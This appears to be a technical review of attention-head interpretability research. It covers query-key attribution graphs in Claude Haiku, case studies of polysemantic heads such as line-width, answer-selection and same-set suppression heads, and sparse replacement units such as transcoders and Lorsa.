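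They also tried two other methods, putting autoencoders on the outputs of the attention layers and replacing those layers with multi-token transcoders. Each feature in these transcoders has its own fixed mixture of the original heads' attention patterns, according to an update on the Transformer Circuits Thread. With both methods, reconstruction errors built up from layer to layer until they dominated the graphs. The chosen method also has a drawback because, without transcoders, one feature's influence on another through an MLP is no longer linear, so an edge representing that influence may apply only to the prompt at hand.

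The second addition, query-key attribution, explains why the heads with high loadings attended where they did. It takes the feature expansion of a single attention score, including the bias and error terms, and sorts the terms by size. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., 2026) describes a later Anthropic tool for studying heads that uses a dictionary of 10 million features. Even with that many features, the list stays manageable because only those active at the two tokens contribute.

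### Aunt Sally

Induction takes two steps, and Kamath and colleagues traced both. In the second step, information moves from "Sally" to the last token, the second "Aunt". A small set of heads moved this information. Their attention scores combined a heuristic that favours any name with one that favours the names of aunts and uncles.

To test this, the researchers selected heads with high loadings between the two tokens, roughly 3 to 10 per cent of all heads. They changed the strength of the "name of aunt/uncle" features at "Sally", but only when calculating these heads' attention. The heads could still copy "Sally" if they attended to it. When the researchers turned the features down, Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts.

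The heads clearly depend on this interaction, but it is harder to say how much, because the description of the experiment alternates between removing the feature and steering it negatively. Negative steering subtracts the feature's direction and can push its strength below zero, so that the feature counts against "Sally" instead of giving it no support. "Sally" is also the only personal name in the prompt, so the general preference for names should still have favoured it.

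The number of heads is large for such a simple prompt. In a model with 5,120 heads, like Chinchilla, 3 to 10 per cent would be about 150 to 500 heads. Kamath and colleagues suspect that when some heads stop attending to "Sally", heads in later layers start attending to it and compensate. When they froze the attention patterns of all the heads they were not steering, they needed to steer fewer than half as many heads for the same effect. This supports their explanation, because if the extra heads had been attending to "Sally" all along, freezing their patterns would have preserved that attention and the number of heads to steer would not have fallen.

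Switching off one head may leave the model's output unchanged even if the model was using that head, because other heads compensate. This makes small interventions hard to interpret. Freezing the other heads prevents compensation, but it puts the model in a state it would never reach by itself.

In the first step, information about "Aunt" moves to "Sally". Most of the edges connect an "Aunt" feature to a feature at "Sally" that means "the last token was Aunt", and nearly all the strong edges pass through the same heads. The largest terms in these heads' attention scores pair a "first name" query feature with a "title before a name" key feature, which is active on words such as "Aunt" and "Mr."

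These heads serve the same function as the previous-token head in Elhage and colleagues' account, but that head attends to the preceding position whatever the words are. The terms listed here involve only content. In a text with both "Aunt Sally" and "Uncle Bob", the head at "Bob" should attend to "Uncle", but content alone can't rule out "Aunt", which is also a title before a name. Kamath and colleagues expect position to matter in such cases and leave it for later work. They note that in a model with rotary embeddings, scores also depend on positional information outside the residual stream, which residual stream features can't represent.

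### Several matches in one score

One attention score can combine several matches between query and key features. For example, Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Mary Sue. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt Mary" with "Sue". One large term in the score pairs "Mary" in the query with "token after Mary" in the key. Another pairs "name of aunt/uncle" in the query with the same feature in the key. The mixed pairs, such as "Mary" with "name of aunt/uncle", contribute little.

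The mixed pairs are weak, so the head must compare at least two directions. If it compared only one query direction with one key direction, the four contributions would form a table of rank one, so the product of the two matched terms would equal the product of the two mixed terms. With matched terms of 3 and 2, the mixed terms would have to multiply to 6, so they could not both be small.

Softmax exponentiates the scores, so terms that add in the score multiply in the attention weight. If each match adds 2 to a position's score, one match raises its weight by a factor of about 7 relative to a position with neither match, and both raise it by about 55. The aunt feature is presumably active on both the first "Mary" and "Sue", so the other match would distinguish them.

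The attention score has more than two terms. For example, the constant part of the query interacts with general name features in the key, so these heads favour names whatever the current token is. Kamath and colleagues call their picture of two interactions "a dramatic oversimplification". They did not report an intervention on this prompt.

The researchers intervened on a French prompt, "Le contraire de "petit" est "", which asks for the opposite of "small" and which Haiku completes with "grand". The older graph had edges from "small" features to "large" features but did not explain the change of meaning. A limited group of heads carried these edges, with "opposite" features among their queries and "adjective" features among their keys. When the researchers suppressed the "opposite" features in the queries, Haiku began to predict "petit" itself and near-synonyms such as "faible" (weak).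 Suppressing the "adjective" features in the keys had a similar but smaller effect.

### Choosing an answer

Another prompt is a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Haiku answers "B". Kamath and colleagues found a fairly small group of heads that attend to the tokens of the correct option. "Correct answer" features are active in the keys at that option. They interact with query features for answering a multiple-choice question, and also with the constant part of the query. The heads are therefore biased towards attending to correct answers in any context, and more strongly when the model has to choose one.

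The researchers turned the "correct answer" features down on option B. In further runs, they also turned them up on A or C. They regard the resulting changes in the model's answer as confirmation of the mechanism.

It is less clear how the model identifies the correct answer. The "correct answer" features seem to draw on a feature for 1945 as the end of the war and on features for "end of World War 2" at the question. But error terms, which have no labels, obscure the inputs from other tokens, so those inputs can't be traced further back.

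Evidence from other models suggests that "correct answer" features can't fully explain how models answer multiple-choice questions. A language model reads from left to right, so it generally can't mark an option as correct before it has read the question. The post *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice* compares prompts that put the question before the options with prompts that put it after them. It covers three Llama 3 models, each on a type of question it answered with at least 90 per cent accuracy in both formats. Nearly the same heads contributed most to the right letter in both formats.

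These heads can therefore select an answer without "correct answer" features at the options. But the same head could match different features in the two formats. When the question comes last, for instance, the query might contain the answer and match the content of the right option. The post acknowledges that its analysis could miss a circuit that uses the same heads but relies on "correct answer" features. The analysis records where heads attend but not which features they match. The two findings are compatible if Haiku uses "correct answer" features only when the question comes first.

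### A refusal that disrupts the choice

The same kind of trace can explain a mistake. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), a collection of preliminary results, reports an experiment on Haiku with 129 two-option questions. Haiku answered them all correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1 per cent when a statement before the question suggested that the user would do harm with the answer.

| Condition | Accuracy |
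|---|---|
| Question alone | 100% |
| With a statement of harmful intent | 48.1% |
| The same, with one refusal feature turned down | 93% |
| The same, with a "harm detection" feature turned up on the wrong option | 81% |

Guessing would score 50 per cent, and a model that consistently withheld the right answer would score far lower, so Haiku was not reliably choosing the wrong answer. In 93 per cent of cases, the "correct answer" feature was still more active on the right option than on the wrong one. But the heads that select the answer often attended more to the wrong option, so the mistake arises in attention, not in a later step that reverses the heads' choice.

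The researchers traced it to a feature in the query that is active when the model refuses a harmful request and offers an alternative. This feature barely interacts with the "correct answer" features, but it interacts negatively with features in the keys that are active on harmful phrases. The negative term can change the balance between the two options only if the harm features are stronger on the correct one, because equally strong features would lower both scores by the same amount. The last row of the table fits this, since turning up "harm detection" on the wrong option lowers its score too.

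Anthropic compared the strength of the interaction with that of 1,000 random pairs of features in the same head and found it was 3.4 standard deviations below their mean. This alone is weak evidence, because about one value in 3,000 in a normal distribution is that low, and a dictionary of 10 million features would have tens of billions of such pairs. The steering experiment is much stronger evidence. Turning the refusal feature down only in the queries of some middle-layer heads worked as well as turning it down everywhere, which shows that the feature has its effect through attention.

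The explanation still has gaps. Turning down "harm detection" on the right option did not consistently restore the right answer, although it should have if no other feature were involved, so several harm features may contribute. Error terms also interact with the refusal feature in ways the researchers have not worked out. The trace also does not show where the behaviour came from. The base model, the version before Anthropic trained it to act as an assistant, answered every question correctly despite the harmful statements.

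### Checking whether a banana is yellow

Kamath and colleagues also asked Haiku to answer yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?" It answered "Yes", but answered "No" when they replaced "yellow" with "red". They expected the model to work out the colour of a banana and compare it with the colour in the prompt, but found no clear evidence that it did.

Both answers depended on information from the "banana" token. In one prompt, this information activated a feature for plausible properties of things, and in the other, a feature for discordant statements. The heads that carried the edges explained the different results. The features at "banana" also differed somewhat between the prompts, but not in a way that explained the results. One group of heads, called concordance heads, attends from the colour to "banana" when the two fit together, and another group, called discordance heads,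 attends when they don't. Each group turns the information at "banana" into a different signal. A graph that adds all the heads together would not show this, because the difference lies in which heads copy the information.

The same heads also check sums. Haiku answers "Yes" to "18+5=23?" and "No" to "18+6=23?". At "23", the query contains a feature for numbers spaced 5 apart, and this feature interacts with the second number in the sum. The table shows how each pair affects the attention score.

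| Query feature | Key feature | Concordance heads | Discordance heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | Banana | Raises | Lowers |
| Red | Banana | Lowers | Raises |
| Interval of 5 | 5 | Raises | Lowers |
| Interval of 5 | 6 | Lowers | Raises |

To test the colour case, Kamath and colleagues took the prompt that said "yellow" and turned one "yellow" feature down and one "red" feature up in the queries of these heads. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". Scaling up the output of a single head of either kind could also change the answer.

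Turning a "No" into a "Yes" with the concordance heads took more steering than turning a "Yes" into a "No" with the discordance heads. The researchers suggest that several concordance heads check different aspects of a statement, and that a "Yes" requires a match on all of them. One clear mismatch might be enough to reject the statement, as a person can reject 24 × 4 = 1,023,331 from the size of the answer alone.

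They conclude that the model can check an answer without first computing it. This holds for the sum, as far as the trace shows, since they found no sign that the model computes 23 or 24 and then compares. But recognising that 18 and 23 are five apart amounts to a subtraction, so the model replaces one calculation with another. The link between bananas and yellow must also be stored somewhere, perhaps in the query-key weights, or the "banana" features may already partly overlap with "yellow" in the directions that the heads read.

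The eigenvalues of W_QK are evidence that overlap plays some role. They skew positive in the concordance heads and negative in the discordance heads, and large positive eigenvalues tend to give similar vectors high scores. This doesn't conflict with O'Desky's theorem, which covers only the symmetric part of W_QK. The eigenvalues of the full matrix and of its symmetric part have the same sum, so if that sum is positive, the symmetric part's positive eigenvalues must have a greater total magnitude than its negative ones. In O'Desky's survey of other models, a negative skew was rarer than a positive one.

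### From one prompt to a rule

Each of these explanations starts from a single prompt. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, a group from five organisations, reproduced and extended the work on attribution graphs. They compare a graph to an execution trace, which records one run of a program. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but it does not directly show how the model adds numbers in general. The group also reports that error terms are often so prevalent that they keep researchers from finding the important circuits. Luger and colleagues studied heads, including one of those that select answers in Haiku, on many kinds of text. They likewise found that attributions for individual examples do not give a rule that predicts a head's behaviour on other inputs.

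It is also hard to explain why a head attends to one position rather than another. The method can list the terms of the score at every position, but someone has to inspect the lists by hand to find out why the other positions scored lower. Luger and colleagues point out that a head could follow the rule "attend to A if it is present, and otherwise to B" simply by giving A a higher score. The terms of B's score would be the same with or without A, so they would not show that the head attends to A instead when A is present. As of May 2026, Anthropic's researchers had studied only one pair of tokens at a time and did not know how often heads use such rules.

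ACC++, Franco and colleagues' method, accounts for the competition because it works with the attention weight itself. Its ranking requires only parts that add up to the scores, so it could be applied to pairs of dictionary features as well as to singular directions.

Open tools have begun to include attention. When Lindsey and colleagues wrote their review, nobody had yet reproduced the attention method on a model with public weights. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) announced that by April 2026 the interpretability website Neuronpedia could draw graphs with attention for Qwen3-1.7B. These graphs list the query features, key features and pairs that contribute most, but they explain the attention of learned units that replace the model's heads. In May 2026, Luger and colleagues released the interface of their tool,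 with demonstrations on some of Haiku's heads and all the heads of Gemma 3 1B. Anyone who wants attributions for another model has to build the part that computes them.

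## Four heads studied across all kinds of text

The heads in Haiku that select answers or check correctness got their names from the prompts on which researchers found them. Kamath and colleagues generally don't expect a head to play only that role on a broader range of text. HeadVis, which Luger and colleagues built, helps researchers find out what else a head does. It shows passages from a broad dataset where the head attends most strongly. For any two tokens, it can also list the pairs of features behind the attention score and behind the head's output.

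Luger and colleagues used it on four heads of Haiku, two of which they knew from studies of a single task. Neuronpedia has since added displays for more than 36,000 heads in 37 open models, as Lin and Chanin (2026) announced in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*.

### An induction head that matches rhymes

To find induction heads, Luger and colleagues measured how much each head attends from a token to whatever followed that token's previous occurrence. They used ordinary text instead of repeated random tokens. The early-layer heads they found often copy literally, while those in middle layers also match tokens that are only similar.

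One of these heads attends from "gleam" in a poem to the line break after "dream". "Gleam" has not appeared before, so the exact rule "A B … A → B" doesn't apply. The largest term in the attention score pairs a query feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line with a key feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The head then copies the line break, as a literal induction head would, so it uses the rhyme to predict the end of the line rather than to choose a rhyming word.

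This head copies exactly, so its inexactness is entirely in the query-key form. Elhage and colleagues describe a matching table with large entries where a token is paired with itself, but this head also gives high scores to different words that share a feature. Other heads match words with their translations or opposites, "aunt" with "uncle", or the first item of one list with the first item of another.

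The evidence for the rhyming head is an attribution for one pair of tokens. Luger and colleagues don't report testing the head on a range of rhymes, so it is unclear how similar two sounds must be for it to respond.

### One head with three behaviours

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues studied how Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025). The model has to infer the width from earlier lines, count the characters in the current line, and check whether the next word fits. For their tests, they removed the line breaks from prose and inserted new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters. One early-layer head helps compute the line width by attending from each line break to an earlier one.

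Luger and colleagues found that this line-width head also does two unrelated things.

| Behaviour | Attends from | Attends to |
|---|---|---|
| Line width | A line break | An earlier line break |
| Years | "776" in 1776 | "1" |
| Split words | "ability" in "interpretability" | "interpret" |

Ordinary prose contains years and long words, so the head was probably doing all three things in the line-breaking texts too. Someone studying line breaks would have had no reason to look for the other two.

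The three patterns involve different tokens, but the head could still have only one behaviour if those tokens produce similar queries and keys. To check, Luger and colleagues took the token pairs for which the head's output was largest and found the directions in which its queries, keys and outputs varied most. The queries, keys and outputs each separated into clusters that matched the three behaviours. They treat this only as a hint, because a direction with a lot of variation may have no effect on the attention score. But few of the other examples they looked at fell outside the three behaviours.

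A more direct test would be to build three separate heads, one for each behaviour, and check whether together they reproduce the original head. Luger and colleagues have not done this.

### Why a list of attributions is not a rule

The tokenizer splits every year from 1000 to 1999 into "1" and a three-digit number. For the years Luger and colleagues examined, the attributions paired a key feature for "1" with a query feature for the other three digits. This suggests the rule "join up any year from 1000 to 1999". But when they substituted different years into the same prompt, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986. They don't explain why it stops there, and the boundary could differ in another prompt.

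The attention patterns and attributions had not revealed this limit. An attribution for 1776 correctly explains one score, but the feature for "987" has its own interaction with "1", which could be much weaker. The head's strongest examples don't show the exception either, as was also the case for the web-address feature in GPT-2 small.

The same problem may affect descriptions written from examples, such as the Python programs in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*. For 95.8 per cent of GPT-2's heads, a program written for a different head fitted the head better than its own program did. Some improvement is inevitable when there are many programs to choose from. In TinyLlama, however, choosing the best program for each head raised the average overlap with the real attention pattern from about 0.35 to 0.74. Many of the programs were therefore poor descriptions of the heads they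 were written for.

### Several behaviours without superposition

The line-width head also shows a difference between heads and neurons. An MLP neuron adds a single fixed direction to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation. If the neuron is active for both years and line breaks, it adds the same direction for both, so later layers need other neurons to tell the two apart. Luger and colleagues count this as superposition by definition.

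For each position it attends to, a head adds W_OV x_i multiplied by the attention weight. This vector depends on the content of that position and can vary along as many independent directions as the head dimension. The head can therefore write information about years in one direction and line widths in another, so later layers can distinguish them from this head's output alone.

A polysemantic head, one with several unrelated behaviours, is not necessarily in superposition with other heads. It could be if each behaviour is also spread over several heads. Luger and colleagues have not determined whether the line-width head is in superposition, and they know of no confirmed case of a behaviour spread over several heads in this way in a real language model.

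### Answer selection as a single behaviour

None of the passages where the answer-selection head attends most strongly is a multiple-choice question. Luger and colleagues were not surprised, because such questions make up a small part of the data and a whole head is unlikely to be devoted to them. The method that had separated the line-width head's behaviours did not separate this head's, because its queries, keys and outputs each formed one continuous cloud.

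The attributions covered different kinds of text, including a multiple-choice question, a function that classifies sentiment, and a dialogue between two speakers. In each case, a key-side feature marked some content as relevant, and a query-side feature indicated that the model was about to produce content matching that mark. The head then copied the content. For the multiple-choice question, the mark was the "correct answer" feature.

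These examples follow the same template, but each uses different features. The query feature for multiple choice, for example, never occurs with the key feature for sentiment. The head could therefore have one general behaviour or many separate ones that happen to have the same form.

Luger and colleagues multiplied the "correct answer" feature by the head's key matrix, W_K, and looked for other features that pointed in a similar direction after the same multiplication. The closest ones also marked relevant content, but in other contexts. These features are nearly perpendicular in the residual stream, but W_K brings them close together. They found the same pattern on the query side. When they repeated the analysis for a year feature in the line-width head, the closest features were all about years.

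This supports their best guess of a single behaviour, but they are not fully convinced. They examined only a handful of examples, and "relevant content" is too vague to test. A precise description would let them search the whole dataset for cases that don't fit.

If the head has a single behaviour, that behaviour may have a high rank, meaning that no small set of directions would capture it. It isn't obvious which part of the head would need many directions. If W_K maps every mark of relevance to nearly the same direction, a single query direction could match them all. The output-value map would still need many directions to copy many kinds of content, as an induction head does to copy many different tokens. The query-key form would need more directions if it also has to distinguish between kinds of mark, for example to find the right speaker in a dialogue.

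A rank-one behaviour is relatively easy to describe because it has one query direction, one key direction and one output direction, each of which may have a name. Luger and colleagues think that many attention behaviours may fit in two to six dimensions, but that some may need nearly the whole head dimension. Researchers have little experience describing such behaviours, and dividing the head into smaller parts would not help if the behaviour has no natural parts.

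### A head that avoids cities in the same country

The fourth head attends mostly from and to names of places, and of some people and teams. In a text about basketball, it attends from "Knicks" to "Kidd" but not from "Nets" to "Kidd", although Jason Kidd is best known for playing for the Nets. This made Luger and colleagues suspect that the head avoids attending between things that belong together. They wrote sentences containing one item that didn't belong, and found that the head attends from "Madrid" to "Messi" rather than to "Modrić", who played for Real Madrid.

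They then generated 185 sentences that each listed five cities as "all cities in" some country, although one of the five was in a different country. In 98 per cent of the sentences, the head attended more strongly from the country's name to the foreign city than to any other city. Choosing a city at random would pick the foreign one 20 per cent of the time.

An earlier layer might have marked the foreign city as out of place, and the head might only be responding to that mark. To test whether the head's own weights could produce the effect, Luger and colleagues computed each country's query from "The country X" and each city's key from "The city X is well known". Neither text contains an odd one out. They subtracted the average query from each query and the average key from each key, then measured the cosine similarities between queries and keys. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors in the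 same direction, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones.

| Comparison | Mean cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Country and its own cities, in the residual stream | +0.17 |
| Country's query and its own cities' keys | −0.47 |
| Country's query and other cities' keys | +0.01 |

A country and its cities are somewhat similar in the residual stream. The head's weights reverse the sign of this similarity, which lowers the scores of the country's own cities but hardly affects the scores of foreign ones. Because softmax normalizes scores across positions, this gives a foreign city a larger share of the attention. If four cities score −2 and the foreign one scores 0, the foreign city gets 65 per cent of the attention among the five, even though nothing in its key matches the query. Luger and colleagues call this same-set suppression.

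It also helped explain a puzzling example from the dataset, where the head attends from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to "a" in "we've had a real laugh". The text is about a trip to Zambia. The largest term in the score pairs an Ivory Coast feature in the query with a Zambian feature at "a". An earlier head had put the Zambian feature there by attending from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit. This link between the heads, which can't be seen from the words alone, is K-composition, the same kind of connection as in an induction circuit.

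To test the explanation, Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with other names and measured the attention to "a".

| Name in the text | Attention to "a" |
|---|---|
| Ivory Coast | 0.87 |
| Zambia | 0.08 |
| Lusaka, the capital of Zambia | 0.10 |
| 51 other African countries (median) | 0.27 |

The low values for Zambia and Lusaka fit the explanation. But the median for other countries is less than a third of the value for Ivory Coast, so a mismatch between countries explains only part of the original attention. The rest must come from something more specific to Ivory Coast, or to how its name splits into tokens.

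The description also leaves out much of what the head does. Some of the head's strongest examples have nothing to do with places. In others it attends between places in the same region, with no odd one out. Luger and colleagues think they have isolated part of what the head does with places, but unlike the line-width head's behaviours, that part doesn't separate cleanly from the rest. The 98 per cent measures how well the description predicts sentences written to test it, not how much of the head's behaviour it covers.

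### How task labels fare on broader text

*Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) criticises the common practice of naming heads after the task on which researchers found them, partly because heads can have several behaviours. A well-known case is a head in GPT-2 small that lowers the probability of the right answer on tasks where that answer is a repeated word. *Copy Suppression* explains what the head does on ordinary text. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared, the head attends to that word and lowers its logit. After "All's fair in love and", it makes a second "love" less likely, which helps the model predict "war". Over ordinary text, the head reduces the model's loss.

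The researchers measured how much of the head's behaviour this description explains by removing everything else from its output. They kept only its attention to the 5 per cent of earlier tokens that the model most strongly expected to come next, and only the part of the output that lowered those tokens' logits. This preserved 76.9 per cent of the head's direct effect on the model's predictions. This test is much stronger than the one behind the 98 per cent figure above, because it covers ordinary text and anything the description misses lowers the score. But the researchers don't explain exactly when the head suppresses a word or how strongly.

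Heads that mainly do one thing seem unusual. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (Oskin, 2026) sorted the attention of all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B into twelve operations, such as attending to the previous token or to an earlier copy of the current one. It excluded attention to sinks, the tokens a head attends to when it has nothing to contribute. The median head's most common operation accounted for only 23 per cent of its remaining attention, and Oskin classed 1,005 heads as diffuse.

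Some of those heads may not be polysemantic, because several of the operations are just ranges of distance. A head whose attention fades smoothly over the last 60 tokens would count as diffuse even if that is all it does. When Oskin merged the twelve operations into four families, 191 heads became nearly pure. The survey also used only novels, so it could miss behaviours that appear only in code or in questions and answers.

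Heads found on narrow tasks often matter on ordinary text. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, predicted each GPT-2 small head's output from its average behaviour towards the tokens present, ignoring their order. They ranked the heads by how far their actual output differed from this prediction. An earlier study of indirect object identification had identified four induction heads and eleven name movers, which copy the right name to the output. The top 20 of the 144 heads included three of these induction heads and five of the name movers. A random 20 would include about two of the fifteen.

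Their labels are less reliable. The five name movers also do some induction, and a study of another task calls one of them a "letter mover". Adler and colleagues gave new labels to nine of the other heads in the top 20, some based on only a few examples, and could not confidently describe two.

A label can also describe a group of heads better than it describes any single head. Researchers call heads that copy information from a long text "retrieval heads", and usually identify them by their average behaviour. In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) checked which heads were copying at each step as a model wrote its answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 13 heads were active at a time, but 238 of the 1,024 were active at some point. The overlap between the active heads and a fixed list of the top 20, measured as the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either,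 was 0.35. It fell to 0.12 with a list of 100.

A list of 100 heads seems to include most of the active ones, contrary to the paper's conclusion that even a longer list leaves most of them out. If all 13 active heads were on the list, this measure would be only 0.13, so a value of 0.12 means that about 12 of them were. The active heads change from step to step, but nearly all of them come from the same hundred or so.

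Whether a head's label seems accurate also depends on the test. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) identified four induction heads in the language model OLMoE on synthetic sequences, then switched them off on web text at positions where induction gives the next token. This reduced the model's top-choice accuracy 7.5 times as much as switching off random heads in the same layers. The heads therefore perform induction on natural text too, but the test doesn't show what they do at other positions.

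*Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) sets a harder test, in which a head's contribution from one prompt must have the expected effect in a prompt that calls for the opposite computation. None of the representative heads tested passed cleanly. Franco and colleagues found that a GPT-2 head can use different signals for similar prompts. The same is true in Gemma-2 2B, where some heads used nearly unrelated signals in two closely related versions of indirect object identification.

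## Replacing heads with simpler units

A head is hard to label if the model spreads some behaviours over several heads. Researchers call this attention superposition, by analogy with features that share the dimensions of the residual stream. If it is common, studying one head at a time gives only misleading fragments, and researchers need to rewrite attention layers in other units. Several groups have trained such units, although the evidence that language models contain attention superposition is still indirect.

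### Toy models of attention superposition

The idea comes from Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, which describes one-layer models trained on random tokens with a few planted skip-trigrams that all began with the same token. For example, if a 0 appeared earlier, 4 should follow 1, and 5 should follow 2. One head can't learn both rules by attending to the 0, because a head's output depends only on the token it attends to. When there were more such rules than heads, the models spread each rule over at least two heads.

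Two months later, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* reported that two heads can follow many of these rules without error. Head A always attends to the current token and predicts what would follow it if a 0 had appeared earlier. If there is a 0, head B attends to it and writes nothing. Otherwise, head B attends to the current token and cancels head A's output.

| Text | Head A | Head B | Total |
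|---|---|---|---|
| 0 … 1 | Raises 4 | Writes nothing | Raises 4 |
| 1, with no earlier 0 | Raises 4 | Lowers 4 | No effect |

Trained models don't separate the two jobs this cleanly, because each head implements some of the rules. Anthropic was no longer certain that this was superposition. A comment on *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* calls the episode a cautionary tale, since an algorithm can look spread out only because researchers have divided it into the wrong parts. The post's example has a similar weakness. Its two heads each attend to a different member of a pair of tokens, but a single head with at least four dimensions can also solve the task.

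In January 2024, Anthropic presented a clearer case, in which a small model had to combine five attention patterns and their output-value maps into two heads. The five formed a geometry like that of features in superposition, though usually only if the output-value maps were sparse. But the model received the five patterns ready-made, so the experiment doesn't show that real heads could produce such mixtures from queries and keys.

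Luger and colleagues are looking for a behaviour that is hard to understand from any one head but becomes clear when several are viewed together. In May 2026 they still knew of no confirmed example from a real language model. The line-breaking heads in Haiku don't qualify, because each makes sense by itself.

### Describing what a layer writes

The simplest method is to leave the heads in place and look for features in their combined output, as Kissane and colleagues did with their autoencoders for GPT-2 small. Each feature direction consists of 12 blocks of 64 numbers, one block per head, and the norm of a block indicates how much that head contributes. A feature that several heads produce has several blocks with large norms.

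To test an autoencoder, researchers replaced the real output with its reconstruction and measured how much the model's loss rose, compared with setting the output to zero. If zeroing raised the loss by 0.1 and the reconstruction raised it by 0.02, for example, the autoencoder recovered 80 per cent of the loss. In GPT-2 small, the autoencoders recovered 76 to 99 per cent, depending on the layer, with an average of 3 to 21 active features. In one layer of Gemma-2B, an autoencoder with 90 active features recovered 75 per cent.

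An autoencoder of this kind takes the layer's output as its input, so the original heads still determine where to attend and what to copy. Its features can describe that output well without explaining how the layer produced it.

### Mixing the original attention patterns

Multi-token transcoders, which Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues presented in *Progress on Attention* in 2025, also replace the part of the layer that reads and moves information. Each unit j has an encoder that computes a strength f_j at every position, a direction d_j in which it writes, and a fixed number m_jh for each original head h:

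output(t) ≈ Σ_j d_j Σ_i (Σ_h m_jh weight_h(t, i)) f_j(x_i)

Training sets the encoder, the direction and the mixture, but the attention weights come from the original heads. If a unit mixes two heads equally, and the heads assign weights of 0.8 and 0.4 to a position, the unit moves 0.6 of its strength from that position. The numbers in the mixture can also be negative. Many units attend positively to the current token and negatively to the previous one, which may let them detect changes between neighbouring tokens.

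Jermyn and colleagues trained transcoders with 100,000 units on single layers of an 18-layer model and compared them with transcoders whose units can each use only one head. The restricted version typically needed two to four times as many active units to reach the same error, and its units attended more often between seemingly unrelated tokens. Jermyn and colleagues don't report how much of a layer's output the unrestricted transcoders reconstruct.

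Jermyn and colleagues count this as evidence of attention superposition. However, duplicated behaviour could explain much of the difference in the number of units. If three heads all attend to the previous token, one mixed unit can do this for all three, even if each head is intelligible on its own. The stray attention in the restricted version is harder to explain by duplication.

The transcoders cannot explain why the model attends where it does, because they take the attention weights as given. They also compute the rest differently from the original layer, because a transcoder's encoder sets negative strengths to zero before it moves any information.

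### Learning new attention patterns

Low-Rank Sparse Attention, or Lorsa, computes its own attention patterns. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, trained it to predict the output of every attention layer in Pythia-160M and Llama-3.1-8B from the layer's input. Each unit is a head that reads along one direction v and writes along one direction o:

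z(t) = Σ_i weight(t, i) (v · x_i),  output(t) = z(t) o

Only the units with the largest z at a position contribute to the output there. In Pythia, about 6,000 units replace the 12 heads of a layer, and 64 are active at each token. In Llama, about 32,000 units replace 32 heads, and 128 are active. Groups of units share query-key weights, so a Pythia layer has only 96 separate query-key forms. Even so, a replacement layer has eight times as many parameters as the original.

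The units can be quite specific. When Llama processes "36+62=", three units bring information about the first number to the last position. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and a third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, so 36 is the only number that all three respond to.

He et al. report that Lorsa left about 11 per cent of the output variance unexplained when it learned its query-key weights, and 12.4 per cent when they fixed these weights to the original ones. They conclude that the learned weights capture information missing from the original ones. But the original weights produce the original attention patterns exactly. With those weights and every unit switched on, Lorsa would need only 12 × 64 = 768 units to reproduce a Pythia layer without error. The learned weights probably fit better because they suit the limit on active units. This suggests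 that the more accurate replacement attends differently from the model it is meant to explain.

He and colleagues also asked how many original heads it takes to account for 90 per cent of a unit's output. In Pythia, about half of the units needed only one head, a quarter needed two, and the rest needed more. (The paper's main text gives the share of units spread over several heads as only about a quarter, but the detailed analysis in its appendix gives about half.) One of the spread-out units predicts "you" by induction and draws almost equally on two induction heads, so this is another behaviour that either head shows alone.

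### The cost of writing in one direction

These methods obtain attention patterns in different ways, but every unit they learn writes along a single direction.

| Method | Attention pattern | Reported fit | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoders on attention outputs | From the original heads | 75–99% of the loss recovered, one layer at a time | GPT-2 small, one layer each of Gemma-2B and a two-layer model |
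| Multi-token transcoders | Fixed mixtures of the original patterns | Only relative comparisons | An 18-layer Anthropic model |
| Lorsa | Newly learned | About 89% of variance | Pythia-160M, Llama-3.1-8B |

A single output direction makes a unit easy to read and keeps unrelated behaviours apart. The line-width head in Haiku, for example, could become separate units for years, split words and line breaks. But Luger and colleagues point out that the same design divides behaviours that belong together, such as copying any token or naming the next item in a series. Kissane and colleagues found hundreds of features that each predict one token by induction, and Lorsa has separate induction units for "you", "ve" and last names.

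This division comes from the limit on how many units can be active. A head with 64 dimensions can copy any token through 64 single-direction pieces, but it would use nearly all of them every time. A dictionary with a separate unit for "board" needs only that unit to copy "board". Training therefore favours many specialized units, none of which shows the general rule "copy whatever followed this token last time".

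Jermyn and colleagues had earlier tried a wide attention layer that could keep such behaviours whole. Its penalty charged each head

(size of W_QK × size of W_OV)^β, with β between ½ and 1

where the size of a matrix is the sum of its singular values. Suppose β is 0.75 and there are eight unrelated skip-trigrams, each of size 1 in both matrices. One head for all eight costs (8 × 8)^0.75 ≈ 22.6, while eight separate heads cost only 8, so the penalty separates them. A head that matches along eight directions and copies along eight also costs 22.6. If eight heads each copied along one direction, each would still need all eight matching directions, and the total would be 8 × 8^0.75 ≈ 38. The penalty therefore keeps this head whole. Some of the trained heads were interpretable, but the researchers could not get the training to work well enough.

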